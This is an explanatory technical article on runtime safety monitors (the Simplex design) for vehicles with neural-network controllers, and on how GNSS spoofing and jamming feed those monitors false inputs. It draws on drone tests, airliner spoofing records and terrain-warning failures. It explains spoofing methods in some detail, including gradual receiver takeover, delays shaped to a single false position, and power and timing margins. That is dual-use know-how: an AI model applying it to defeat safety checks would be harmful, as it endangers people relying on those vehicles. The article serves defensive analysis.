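# Spoofing and jamming of the simple sensors that runtime monitors trust

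## Runtime monitors and the sensors they trust

A runtime monitor is a simple checker that watches a running system and switches control from its main controller to a fallback when danger nears. The fallback is a simple controller or manoeuvre, such as full braking, whose behaviour engineers have verified in advance. Engineers put such monitors in cars, drones and aircraft whose main controller is too complex to prove correct, often because it contains a neural network. To detect danger, the monitor often uses measurements from simple sensors such as satellite positioning, lidar, radar or a camera that reads printed markers. An attacker can falsify or drown out the signals that all of these sensors depend on. Using simple sensors may therefore remove the system's weakest point or only move it from the neural network to the sensor signals.

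### The Simplex design

Most runtime monitors descend from Simplex, an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the late 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a tutorial on Simplex and related designs, which engineers call runtime assurance. In each control cycle, the main controller reads the vehicle's state (its position, speed and so on) and proposes a command. The monitor uses the same state and the proposed command to predict the state one step later. If a fallback controller could still bring the vehicle to safety from that predicted state, the command passes through unchanged. Otherwise, a switch sends the fallback's command to the brakes or control surfaces instead. Some systems return control to the main controller as soon as the danger clears, while others keep the fallback in control until a stated condition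 is met, such as a reset by a human operator.

This design is attractive for economic as much as technical reasons. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which are all small. They can then replace the main controller as often as they like without repeating the proof.

The main controller can also be a person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter continually predicts the path the aircraft would fly if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and it performs that manoeuvre when the predicted path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. In May 2016 the system recovered a jet less than 3,000 feet above the Arizona desert after its student pilot passed out in a turn. For learned controllers, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer as the last line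 of defence for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose neural networks.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

A monitor that checked only whether the next position is safe would act too late, because physical systems have inertia (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*). Simplex designs therefore work with three sets of states. A car driving straight at a wall illustrates them, with its state described by two numbers, the distance *d* to the wall and the speed *v*.

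The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment, which here means *d* > 0. Hobbs and colleagues offer an extreme member of it: a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet. The recoverable set is smaller. It contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A car that brakes with deceleration *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so its recoverable set is *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*). (Names vary in the literature. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and keep "safe set" for the smaller one.)

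The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor switches to the fallback. It has to begin before the edge of the recoverable set, because the monitor checks only at intervals, brakes take time to bite, and measurements carry some error. If *τ* is the total delay and *m* a margin for error, the switching rule is to brake when

*d* ≤ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vτ* + *m*.

Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), brakes at 7.5 m/s², has a total delay of 0.2 seconds and keeps a margin of 2 metres. It covers 3 metres during the delay and another 15 while braking, so with the margin included, the monitor triggers at 20 metres.

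The monitor's code works correctly in each of the following cases, but the sensor gives it a wrong reading. If the sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres, the monitor triggers at a reading of 20 metres, when the wall is really 15 metres away. After the delay, 12 metres remain, but the car needs 15 to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h). An error of 2 metres would have used up the margin without causing a crash. If the sensor doesn't detect the wall, the car hits the wall at its full speed of 15 metres per second.

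A larger margin would tolerate larger errors, but it also makes the monitor interrupt more often. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. From the results, the developers of the F-16 system concluded that an automatic recovery is a nuisance unless it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Any allowance for false measurements has to fit within that limit.

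### Why designers choose simple sensors

There is a strong case for keeping learned perception (software trained on data to turn camera, lidar or radar data into objects and positions) out of the monitor. A trained network captures correlations between its examples and their labels, and nobody can yet trace a causal path from input to output that would guarantee the detection of every truck. Proving even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so in practice the work can grow explosively with the network's size. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the system did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, the perception software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring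 her. A monitor built on the same kind of software could easily miss the same truck or pedestrian.

According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety standards for road vehicles and airborne software keep unverifiable network outputs out of the layer that provides the safety guarantee.

So designers turn to sensors whose output follows from simple physics, and four types matter most. A receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, computes its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. A lidar sends out laser pulses and converts the delay of each reflection into a distance. A radar does the same with radio waves, and also measures relative speed from the shift in their frequency. A camera can use geometry to compute its position relative to a fiducial marker, which is a printed pattern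 of known size and code.

Simplicity also improves security. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a geometric lidar detector whose failure modes can be described in ordinary terms, such as missing obstacles that are too low or slope too gently. The paper argues that limits of this kind give some protection against objects shaped to fool a neural network, whose failures often can't be described this way.

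### Perception Simplex and its guarantee

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea to obstacle detection. Its main controller is a full self-driving system, Baidu's Apollo 5.0, which uses learned perception. Its monitor runs a classical lidar algorithm, Depth Clustering, and compares the obstacles detected by each. If the lidar algorithm finds an obstacle that the learned perception has missed, and the car could collide with it within the time it needs to stop, the monitor applies the brakes. The monitor does not classify obstacles, because avoiding a collision requires only the distance to an obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross.

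The algorithm uses slope to separate obstacles from the ground. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at a slightly different angle, so it measures a column of points in every direction. The algorithm computes the slope between neighbouring points in a column, starting from the lowest, which it treats as ground. The slope stays near zero on a flat road but jumps towards 90 degrees at the back of a car. If the jump exceeds a set threshold (10 degrees in the published tests), the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle. If an upright obstacle is tall enough for two neighbouring beams to hit it, at least one jump must reach 45 degrees, so the algorithm cannot miss it.

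Beams spread apart with distance, and an obstacle must therefore be taller to catch two of them from farther away. The exact minimum height is a jagged curve. Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line above it and obtained a usable bound: the algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and on the algorithm's settings. For the lidar they analysed, the jagged curve itself stayed below half a metre out to the sensor's range of 75 metres.

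This bound yields a speed limit. If a regulator fixes the lowest obstacle that a car must avoid, the bound gives the distance at which detection is certain. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a stopping distance *D*, and with deceleration *a* and a worst-case computing delay *L* the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second (about 64 km/h), with a stopping distance of roughly 21 metres. They then ran 2,400 simulations, deleting the obstacle from the learned system's output in some of them. Below the speed limit, the monitored car did exactly as well as one that braked fully from the first instant. The proof covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not crossing traffic.

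The detector also did well on recorded data. In 16 scenes from Waymo's public driving dataset, Bansal and colleagues counted 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 as possibly missed. The researchers checked these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the algorithm had detected but split in two, which left no missed obstacles. They judged the flagged cases themselves, and all the scenes were in clear weather, but the result is impressive for such a simple detector.

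The 2026 successor, Synergistic Simplex, addresses the design's main practical fault, stopping too often. It uses the learned system's lane detection to check whether an obstacle is in the car's way. In simulations with an undetected obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the car finished its route in seven runs out of ten with the new monitor, compared with one out of ten with the older one. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unmonitored car crashed in every run, while neither monitored version crashed.

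The proof assumes that every beam striking a solid object within range returns from the first object it meets, strongly enough for the sensor to record it. Fog, dust and extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces break this condition. Bansal and colleagues deal with fog by shortening the assumed range, which lowers the speed limit, provided that something else measures the visibility. The 2022 analysis excludes attackers, stating that "we only consider benign faults, not LiDAR spoofing attacks". Four years later, Bansal and colleagues still list the absence of corrupted signals among their assumptions and leave sensor failures to other methods. The guarantee therefore holds only for genuine returns.

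### Where a false signal enters

Spoofing makes a sensor report a false but plausible measurement. Jamming drowns out the sensor's signal, so the sensor reports nothing or noise. A relay captures a genuine signal and resends it later or from another place, so the content is authentic but the timing or origin is wrong. With sensors that detect objects, spoofing can take the form of injection, which makes the sensor report an absent object, or removal, which makes it miss a real one. The unit of attack is the channel, a measurement path that an attacker can corrupt as a whole. How many false channels a monitor can tolerate depends on how well the remaining ones determine the vehicle's state.

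The path from the world to the brakes looks like this:

surroundings → signal → sensor → measured state → monitor → switch → brakes

Verification covers the steps from the measured state to the switch. A false signal enters earlier, between the surroundings and the sensor, and reaches the monitor looking like an ordinary reading. The verified code then behaves as proved, but it acts on the wrong input.

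The proofs have the same gap. Mehmood and colleagues prove that a vehicle which starts with a safe plan stays safe whatever its main and fallback controllers output, as long as the monitor accepts a new plan only if it is safe from the current state *x*. In their model, *x* is both the vehicle's true state and the state that the monitor reads. Disturbances can move the vehicle but cannot alter the measurement. If the monitor reads a false *x*, it may approve a plan that is safe from that state but not from the vehicle's true state.

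*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used Simplex to defend against malicious code in the main controller. Simplex suits this job because an infected controller can do harm only by pushing the physical system towards danger, and the monitor measures the physical system. The defence covers only dangers that the designers listed in advance. Spoofing, unlike malware in the main controller, corrupts the measurements on which this defence relies.

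The learned main controller does not necessarily provide an independent check on the monitor's sensor readings. In the 2026 simulations, both systems read lidar, although the learned system also had cameras. Synergistic Simplex includes a theorem that the monitor must not use the output of any learned component upstream of the obstacle detection it checks, because a single fault there could affect both. A shared lidar is also upstream of both, but the analysis excludes this risk by assuming that sensors are faultless.

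A monitor with false inputs can fail to trigger the fallback when the system is in danger (a missed trigger) or trigger it when the system is safe (a false trigger). Removal tends to cause missed triggers and injection tends to cause false ones, while a false position can cause either, depending on the direction of the shift. In Perception Simplex, a false trigger seems easier to cause. A missed trigger leads to a crash only if the learned perception also fails to detect the obstacle, whereas a phantom obstacle detected only by the lidar algorithm is enough to stop the car, because the monitor overrides the learned perception in every such disagreement.

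The effect of jamming depends on how the monitor is designed to handle missing data. If it treats missing data as a clear road, jamming causes missed triggers, but if it starts the fallback, anyone with a jammer can stop the vehicle. The F-16 system does not start a recovery when a subsystem that supports it has failed. This is sensible because the aircraft might otherwise pull the wrong way near the ground, but it leaves the pilot unprotected while the failure lasts.

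Bansal and colleagues treat an obstacle reported as closer than it is as a loss of performance rather than a direct collision risk, which is right for a car on an empty road. In other settings, false triggers can do more harm. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would also remove its protection against real collisions. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error, but those rates describe random faults, whereas an attacker can choose when to cause an error.

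## Satellite positioning: how false positions are produced

A monitor that keeps a drone inside its permitted area usually reads the drone's position from a GNSS receiver. The receiver computes this position from the arrival times of satellite signals, so nearly every attack either hides those signals or changes their timing.

### Position from arrival times

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth, so their signals take at least 67 milliseconds to reach the ground. Each satellite broadcasts a timed code and data about its orbit, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A European Space Agency (ESA) textbook explains the geometry with a ship and several lighthouses that sound a signal at known times. Sound travels at 340 metres per second, so if a signal takes 20 seconds to arrive, the ship is somewhere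 on a circle of radius 6.8 kilometres around that lighthouse. A second lighthouse narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third shows which point is the ship's position.

The ship's clock complicates matters. If it is wrong by an unknown amount, every measured distance is wrong too, and all by the same amount. GNSS receivers have this problem because they contain cheap quartz clocks, while the satellites carry atomic ones. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so even a tiny clock error would ruin the result. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown to solve for. For a satellite at the known location (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *zᵢ*), the measured distance is

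*Rᵢ* = √((*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)² + (*z* − *zᵢ*)²) + *cδ*,

where (*x*, *y*, *z*) is the receiver's position, *δ* is the amount by which its clock runs ahead, and *c* is the speed of light. Engineers call *Rᵢ* a pseudorange, because it contains the clock error as well as the true range. Four unknowns require at least four satellites.

*Code Based Positioning (SPS)* (Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares, 2011) describes the usual way to solve these equations. The receiver starts from a rough guess, replaces the curved equations with straight-line approximations, solves those, and repeats from the improved position. A few rounds are typically enough, even if the first guess is the centre of the Earth. With more than four satellites, the equations rarely agree exactly, so the receiver chooses the position that fits them best. The remaining differences between the measured and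 predicted pseudoranges are called residuals, and large ones suggest that some measurement is wrong.

### Equal and unequal delays

In the linear approximation, the coefficients for movement east, north and up depend on the satellite's direction, but the coefficient for the clock error is always 1. The receiver therefore can't distinguish a delay that affects all signals equally from a clock error.

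Suppose a receiver uses one satellite directly overhead and three others 30 degrees above the horizon in the east, west and north. The table shows the receiver's solution when an attacker lengthens some pseudoranges. An extra 300 metres corresponds to a delay of one microsecond.

| Extra length: east, west, north, overhead (m) | Change in computed position | Computed time |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 300, 300, 300 | none | 1 µs late |
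| 0, 300, 0, 0 | 173 m east, 173 m north, 300 m up | 1 µs late |
| 0, 173, 87, 87 | 100 m east | 0.29 µs late |

In the first row, the clock changes and the position stays the same. In the second row, a delay to one satellite shifts the computed position along every axis, by 387 metres in total. Four equations with four unknowns always have an exact solution here, so the receiver has no sign of the error. A fifth satellite, low in the south, would reveal it, because that satellite's pseudorange should have grown by 300 metres if the new solution were right, but it has not changed.

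The third row is the dangerous one because its delays are exactly those that a receiver 100 metres farther east would measure, apart from a small clock error. The residuals stay at zero however many satellites the receiver uses, as long as the attacker calculates the right delay for each one. An error of 5 metres, which was enough to make the car in the braking example hit the wall, corresponds to a timing change of only 17 nanoseconds.

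### Weak signals with a public structure

A GPS signal is far weaker than the surrounding radio noise when it reaches the ground. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical signal-to-noise ratio of −21 decibels, so the noise carries about 125 times as much power as the signal.

A receiver can still find the signal because each GPS satellite repeats its own sequence of 1,023 binary values, generated by a published rule. The receiver generates the same sequence, slides it along the incoming mixture of signal and noise, and adds up how well the two agree at each offset. Noise mostly cancels in this sum, but the satellite's signal produces a sharp peak when the sequences line up. The position of that peak gives the signal's arrival time. A feedback loop then follows the peak as the satellite and the vehicle move, a state engineers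 call lock.

Jamming is easy because a jammer only has to raise the noise enough to hide these peaks. Radio power in free space falls with the square of distance, so a signal from 20 kilometres away arrives about a million times stronger than one sent with equal power from GPS orbit. According to *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025), an attacker is limited mainly by power and line of sight, and the line of sight to an airliner at cruising altitude can extend to about 300 miles.

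Attackers can imitate civilian positioning signals because the signal structure is public, so that any receiver can find them. Most civilian signals carry no proof of their origin, although Europe's Galileo has begun to sign its satellite messages. Military GPS signals use secret codes, so an attacker without the key cannot generate them but can still capture and resend them.

Spoofing can happen by accident. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, someone failed to terminate a GNSS signal simulator properly, and many smartphones within about 10 metres locked on to its output and reported the wrong date or time. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident.

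### What happens inside the receiver

When a jammer switches on, the correlation peaks become less distinct and the tracking loops follow them less accurately. With enough interference, the loops lose the peaks and the receiver reports that it has no position. A monitor can at least recognise this state, however it is designed to respond.

The receiver then searches for the signals again, which gives a spoofer a chance to supply false ones. *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* (Psiaki and Humphreys, 2016) describes two main ways to make a receiver follow false signals, and the simpler one starts with jamming. If the false signals are much stronger than the genuine ones when the search begins, the receiver will very probably lock on to them. The computed position can jump by many kilometres, but the jump may not look suspicious if the receiver has just been without a position.

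The second way avoids any interruption. The attacker works out what the genuine signals look like at the victim's antenna and transmits copies that arrive at the same moment, at first too weakly to have any effect. Each false peak sits on top of a true one. As the copies grow stronger, the tracking loop follows the combined peak, which the false signal now dominates. The attacker then shifts the timing of the copies little by little, and the loop moves with them, leaving the true peak behind without ever losing lock. The shifts for the different satellites match a single false position, like the delays in the third row of the table, so the residuals remain small. This method is much harder for the attacker, who has to know where the victim's antenna is and how it moves.

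Argo and colleagues classify spoofing attempts by which signals the receiver ends up tracking. If it tracks only genuine signals, the attempt has failed, although the false signals may still add noise. If it tracks only false signals, the attacker controls the reported position, which is wrong but consistent. If it tracks a mixture, the receiver may report a skewed position, the false position or none at all, and it is hard to predict which.

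Argo and colleagues review two rounds of phone tests in which the success of spoofing varied greatly with the conditions. In the first, researchers tried to move three Android phones to a false location 144 kilometres away by imitating GPS in one frequency band. The phones often tracked the false signals but did not use them to calculate their position, so they either kept their true position or lost satellite positioning. The researchers suspected that genuine signals in a second band, together with positioning from mobile and Wi-Fi networks, had protected the phones. The same team then tested 18 devices, brought the false location to within 12 kilometres and jammed the genuine signals first. This time the phones were much more likely to report the false position. Jamming probably contributed, but the team also changed the distance and the set of phones, so its separate effect is unknown.

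Equipment made for road vehicles is also vulnerable. Jiménez and colleagues transmitted false GPS signals to commercial units that cars and roadside stations use to exchange their positions. The signals simulated driving at steady speeds of 90, 145 and 200 km/h, and the attack degraded the service without being detected.

Jamming and spoofing leave different traces in the radio signal. Both add power to the band, but jamming lowers the ratio of satellite signal to noise, whereas a false signal can keep that ratio high. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, combined measurements of power and this ratio to distinguish normal, jammed and spoofed conditions. They validated the method on data from Jammertest, a series of controlled interference trials in Norway. The method is inexpensive, but a spoofer who adds very little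 power is harder to detect this way.

### The geometry of capture

*On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* (Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, 2011) was the first systematic analysis of the minimum power an attacker needs and where the attacker has to be. It starts with the geometry, leaving genuine signals aside. An attacker targeting a single civilian receiver can choose any false position and transmit from anywhere within range, because the timing of the false signals can make up for the transmitter's location.

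When false signals all come from a single antenna, every receiver within range computes the same false position. The signals travel the same path to a given receiver, so a receiver farther away gets them all later by the same amount. This equal delay slightly changes the receiver's clock error but not its computed position. A ship's crew therefore has a simple test for spoofing, which is to check whether two receivers at opposite ends of the ship report the same position.

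To defeat that test, an attacker has to give each receiver its own false position while keeping their spacing and relative clock offsets intact. This takes several antennas, and for every imitated satellite the choice of places to put one shrinks as the number of receivers grows:

- With two receivers, the antenna can stand anywhere on a particular curved surface, half of a hyperboloid.
- With three, only a curve remains.
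- With four, there are at most two possible points, and with five or more at most one.

For a group of five or more receivers that keeps its formation, the only possible location for the attacker's antenna is the satellite's claimed position, shifted and turned in the same way as the group. The attacker cannot change the claimed position when spoofing military receivers, so the antenna would have to be about as far away as a real satellite. With civilian signals, the attacker can also falsify the satellite positions in the message, which allows more freedom in placing the antenna.

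These limits assume that every false signal reaches every receiver. An attacker who could aim a separate narrow beam at each antenna would avoid these limits. Psiaki and Humphreys think this would probably be practical only if the victim cooperated, as a fishing crew might do to hide where its boat has been.

An attacker who can only capture and resend military signals can delay them but cannot send them early. Delaying the signals by different amounts can still produce a false position, as in the third row of the table, where no signal arrives early. But the attacker cannot move the receiver's clock forward while leaving its position unchanged, because every signal would have to arrive before its genuine counterpart.

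Tippenhauer and colleagues then tested the gradual takeover on one commercial receiver. They fed it simulated genuine and false signals through a cable, ran each setting five times, and counted a takeover as seamless if the receiver never lost its position. When the two signals had equal power, the takeover was unreliable, and in one run the receiver followed the false position for a while and then returned to the true one. When the false signal was 2 decibels stronger, or about 1.6 times the power, the receiver switched consistently. They judged this difference too small for power-based detectors to notice in practice.

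Timing was more demanding. The false signals had to match the genuine ones to within about 75 nanoseconds, so the attacker would need to know the victim's distance to within roughly 22 metres. A larger error made the receiver lose lock, which a system could treat as a warning. After each takeover, the false position accelerated away at 0.5 m/s², more gently than a car pulling away from traffic lights, which produces an error of 25 metres after ten seconds. These tolerances are for one receiver of its time, and Tippenhauer and colleagues do not present them as general limits.

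### Tests on a drone

The cable experiments did not show what happens to a vehicle steering by a false position. In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team tested this on its own small unmanned helicopter at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the tests. The drone hovered at about 60 feet while the team transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals lined up with the genuine ones to within metres and captured the receiver at once.

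The team then made the receiver report a slow drift away from the hover point. The autopilot, working as designed, corrected for the drift by flying the other way, so a false upward drift made the aircraft descend. A safety pilot stood by to take over.

The descent shows that adding a second sensor does not necessarily protect a system. This drone took its direct measurements of height only from an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. However, the filter that combined its sensors used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height before each altimeter reading, so the height estimate still depended on GPS. That dependence was enough for the team to force the drone down in three demonstrations.

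Kerns, Shepard and colleagues developed this work into a fuller theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They consider a drone captured when the spoofer gains the ability to eventually dictate its position and velocity estimates, which is separate from controlling its actual movement. They analyze both covert attacks, which try to avoid detection, and overt ones, which do not, and conclude that a captured drone could end up far from its flight plan without raising an alarm.

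Steering a captured drone precisely is hard because the spoofer has broken the autopilot's feedback loop and has to replace it. This requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time and predicting how its controller will respond. Shepard and colleagues concluded that making a drone crash is not difficult but fine control is. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022), which tested popular commercial drones in a closed chamber, also describes full control without a crash as a considerable challenge. Even the easier attack, causing a crash, is a serious problem for a monitor.

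### False tracks in aircraft broadcasts

In 2016, Psiaki and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious use of the gradual method. Spoofing of some kind has since become a daily occurrence in several parts of the world, and it can be detected from the positions that airliners broadcast. Nearly all airliners broadcast their position twice a second, usually straight from GPS, for air traffic control and other aircraft, and volunteers on the ground collect these messages. When an aircraft in steady flight suddenly reports a position hundreds of kilometres away, its receiver has almost certainly picked up a false signal.

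In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, Lo, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) used these broadcasts to map the false tracks. Many are circles, and others are semicircles, straight lines or eleven-sided polygons. Their dimensions vary by region.

| Region | Typical size of the false track | Reported speed | Likely target, according to Lo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
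| Russia | 2–11 km | about 200 km/h near Smolensk | cruise missiles or large fixed-wing drones |
| India–Pakistan border | about 300 m | about 110 km/h | small military drones |
| Myanmar | 60–400 m | about 70 km/h on the largest circle | small commercial drones |

Airliners cruise at about 900 km/h, so none of these tracks would suit them. The spoofing seems to be aimed at drones and missiles and to affect airliners incidentally. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on the shape and speed of the tracks, not on knowledge of the operators. Lo and colleagues report the Smolensk speed inconsistently, as 200 km/h in one passage, which is close to the cruising speed of a Shahed-136 attack drone, and as 200 knots in another, which is nearly twice as fast.

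Some false tracks resemble an approach to an airport. Over the Black Sea, false signals have made aircraft appear to be on approach to airports in Crimea. In March 2025, a Qatar Airways Airbus A350 passing Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, reported positions that traced three quarters of a circle and then a straight line north. Lo and colleagues suggest the track may imitate the final turn towards a runway. In the eastern Mediterranean, spoofers have made aircraft appear to be at the airports of Beirut and Cairo.

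Kaliningrad also provides field evidence of jamming followed by spoofing. Jamming there affects aircraft up to about 250 kilometres away. On 9 March 2025, a small Embraer jet lost its GPS position, reported false positions in Kaliningrad, lost those too, and then recovered its true position. This sequence is consistent with a spoofer capturing the receiver while it was trying to reacquire satellite signals, but the aircraft's broadcasts cannot show what happened in the receiver's tracking loops.

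Many of the spoofers seem to operate for most of the day. In Myanmar, the false circles persisted through the earthquake of March 2025, when international rescue teams needed satellite positioning. Lo and colleagues can detect spoofing only where airliners fly and someone on the ground receives their broadcasts, so a gap in the record may not mean that the spoofing stopped. Detections on the India–Pakistan border stopped briefly in late April and early May 2025, probably because fighting had driven away the airliners.

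An aircraft's broadcast position typically comes straight from GPS, bypassing its other navigation sensors, so the broadcasts can show a circle that the aircraft did not fly and its crew may not have seen. Felux and colleagues report that most passenger aircraft have been good at detecting spoofing and excluding GPS from their own position estimate, while smaller aircraft often have fewer alternatives to GPS. A monitor that reads GPS directly is as exposed to spoofing as the broadcast.

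### Why more constellations help so little

Many receivers can guard against spoofing by combining GPS with Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou, which gives them dozens of signals to compare. If an attacker imitates only GPS in one frequency band, the receiver can use the other signals to detect the false position. Genuine signals in a second band may have helped in this way in the first round of phone tests. Airliners cannot yet use this defence because, according to Felux and colleagues, the avionics of all major manufacturers use GPS alone.

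The extra signals are only partly independent, because they all arrive through the same antenna, all are weak, and several of the systems share frequency bands so that one receiver can use them together. A jammer that covers those bands affects every constellation in them. Lo and colleagues recorded this in May 2025 with a receiver in the Polish port of Gdynia, about 90 kilometres from Kaliningrad. Interference appeared in both of the main civilian GPS bands, L1 and L5, and also affected Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS. The receiver was near the edge of the interference, so its signals were only moderately degraded, and it was not spoofed. The recordings are therefore evidence of jamming across constellations, but not of spoofing that imitates all four. The aircraft broadcasts cannot settle whether such spoofing happens, because they depend only on the GPS signal in the L1 band.

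The main obstacle to imitating every constellation at once is effort. The structures of their civilian signals are published, and an attacker can delay each satellite's signal to fit the same false position. A relay requires even less knowledge, because one antenna that picks up the whole band and resends it reproduces every constellation in that band, including encrypted signals. Any receiver that locks on to the rebroadcast computes the position of the relay's receiving antenna.

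The number of satellites is therefore the wrong measure of redundancy. Thirty satellites protect a receiver well against the failure of one, because that fault leaves a large residual. But they form a single channel against a transmitter that can reach the antenna and cover all the bands in use, so a monitor's designers should count them as one.

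## Terrain warnings and geofences fed false positions

Airliners already carry a certified safety monitor that relies on satellite positioning, the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which detects when the flight path leads into the ground. False positions have made it unreliable in everyday service. In Simplex terms, the crew and autopilot are the main controller, and the fallback is a steep climb. The system calls "PULL UP", but a pilot has to make the switch by flying the climb.

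### How the warning works

OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, describes the forward-looking function of this system. It works in four steps:

1. A GNSS receiver supplies the aircraft's position and altitude.
2. The system looks up that position in a database of terrain, obstacles and runways.
3. It projects a caution zone and a warning zone ahead of the aircraft, along the path it expects.
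4. If stored terrain falls inside the warning zone, the cockpit loudspeaker calls "PULL UP".

A map-based terrain warning compares the aircraft's reported position and altitude with stored terrain heights, without sensing the terrain itself. Suppose an aircraft at 1,400 metres is heading for a ridge 1,500 metres high. If a false signal puts its altitude at 2,400 metres, the system computes 900 metres of clearance and gives no warning, which is a missed trigger. If an aircraft cruising at 10,000 metres gets a false altitude of 1,000 metres, the same ridge causes a false trigger. A false horizontal position can cause either error, because the system then checks the wrong part of the map.

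*Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) opens with a "pull up!" alert that sounded in an American Airlines Boeing 777 at 32,000 feet over Pakistan in March 2024. No mountain reaches that height, so a false horizontal position alone can hardly explain the warning, and the altitude was probably false too. This fits OPSGROUP's account that the terrain warning system can take its horizontal position from inertial navigation when GPS is missing but depends on GPS for altitude.

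According to IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a briefing from the international pilots' federation, some navigation systems give satellite positions priority and can adopt a false one even when the inertial position is sound. The terrain system's predictive modes are exposed whichever position the navigation system uses, because they take the raw satellite position directly. The terrain system therefore keeps using GPS even after the crew sets the navigation computer to ignore it. OPSGROUP found that many pilots believed this setting also stopped the terrain system from using GPS.

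GPS spoofing does not affect the system's older, basic modes. They use a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. They combine this height and its rate of change with the position of the flaps and landing gear and the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway.

Radio altimeters measure only the height above the ground below the aircraft, so they can't detect rising terrain ahead. An aircraft flying level at 130 metres per second (about 250 knots), 300 metres above a plain, would reach a 30-degree slope 4 kilometres ahead in 31 seconds. Until then, its radio altimeter would read a steady 300 metres. The ground would then rise towards the aircraft at 75 metres per second, leaving the crew 4 seconds before impact. A system with a correct position and a terrain map could warn them half a minute earlier.

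### Reports, recordings and affected flights

On 3 July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its safety bulletin on satellite interference, SIB 2022-02R4. The bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), lists spurious "PULL UP" alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some alerts led to rapid climbs that the crews had not coordinated with air traffic control.

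Such a climb is more dangerous than it sounds, because cockpit systems give terrain warnings priority over traffic alerts. A false terrain warning can therefore hold back a genuine alert about an aircraft in the path of the climb. This priority makes sense as long as terrain warnings are reliable because, unlike a mountain, another aircraft may turn away.

EASA's recommendations are not mandatory. The agency does not currently consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a binding directive, but it calls the bulletin interim and says directives may follow.

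One unnamed control centre told OPSGROUP that its controllers filed 2,021 reports of jamming and spoofing from January to July 2024, including 36 of terrain warnings and 8 of uncoordinated climbs. We can't calculate a rate from these counts without the centre's total traffic.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has both counts and rates. Faqir (2025), in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*, presents them for January 2023 to September 2024:

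| Event | Who or what supplied the data | Number | Per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | airlines' incident reports | 25,756 | 0.54 |
| Spoofing | airlines' incident reports | 10,497 | 0.21 |
| Terrain warning, any phase | airlines' incident reports | 8,896 | 0.19 |
| Terrain warning in cruise | aircraft recorders | 15,023 | 1.20 |
| Loss of GPS signal | aircraft recorders | 998,073 | 79.85 |

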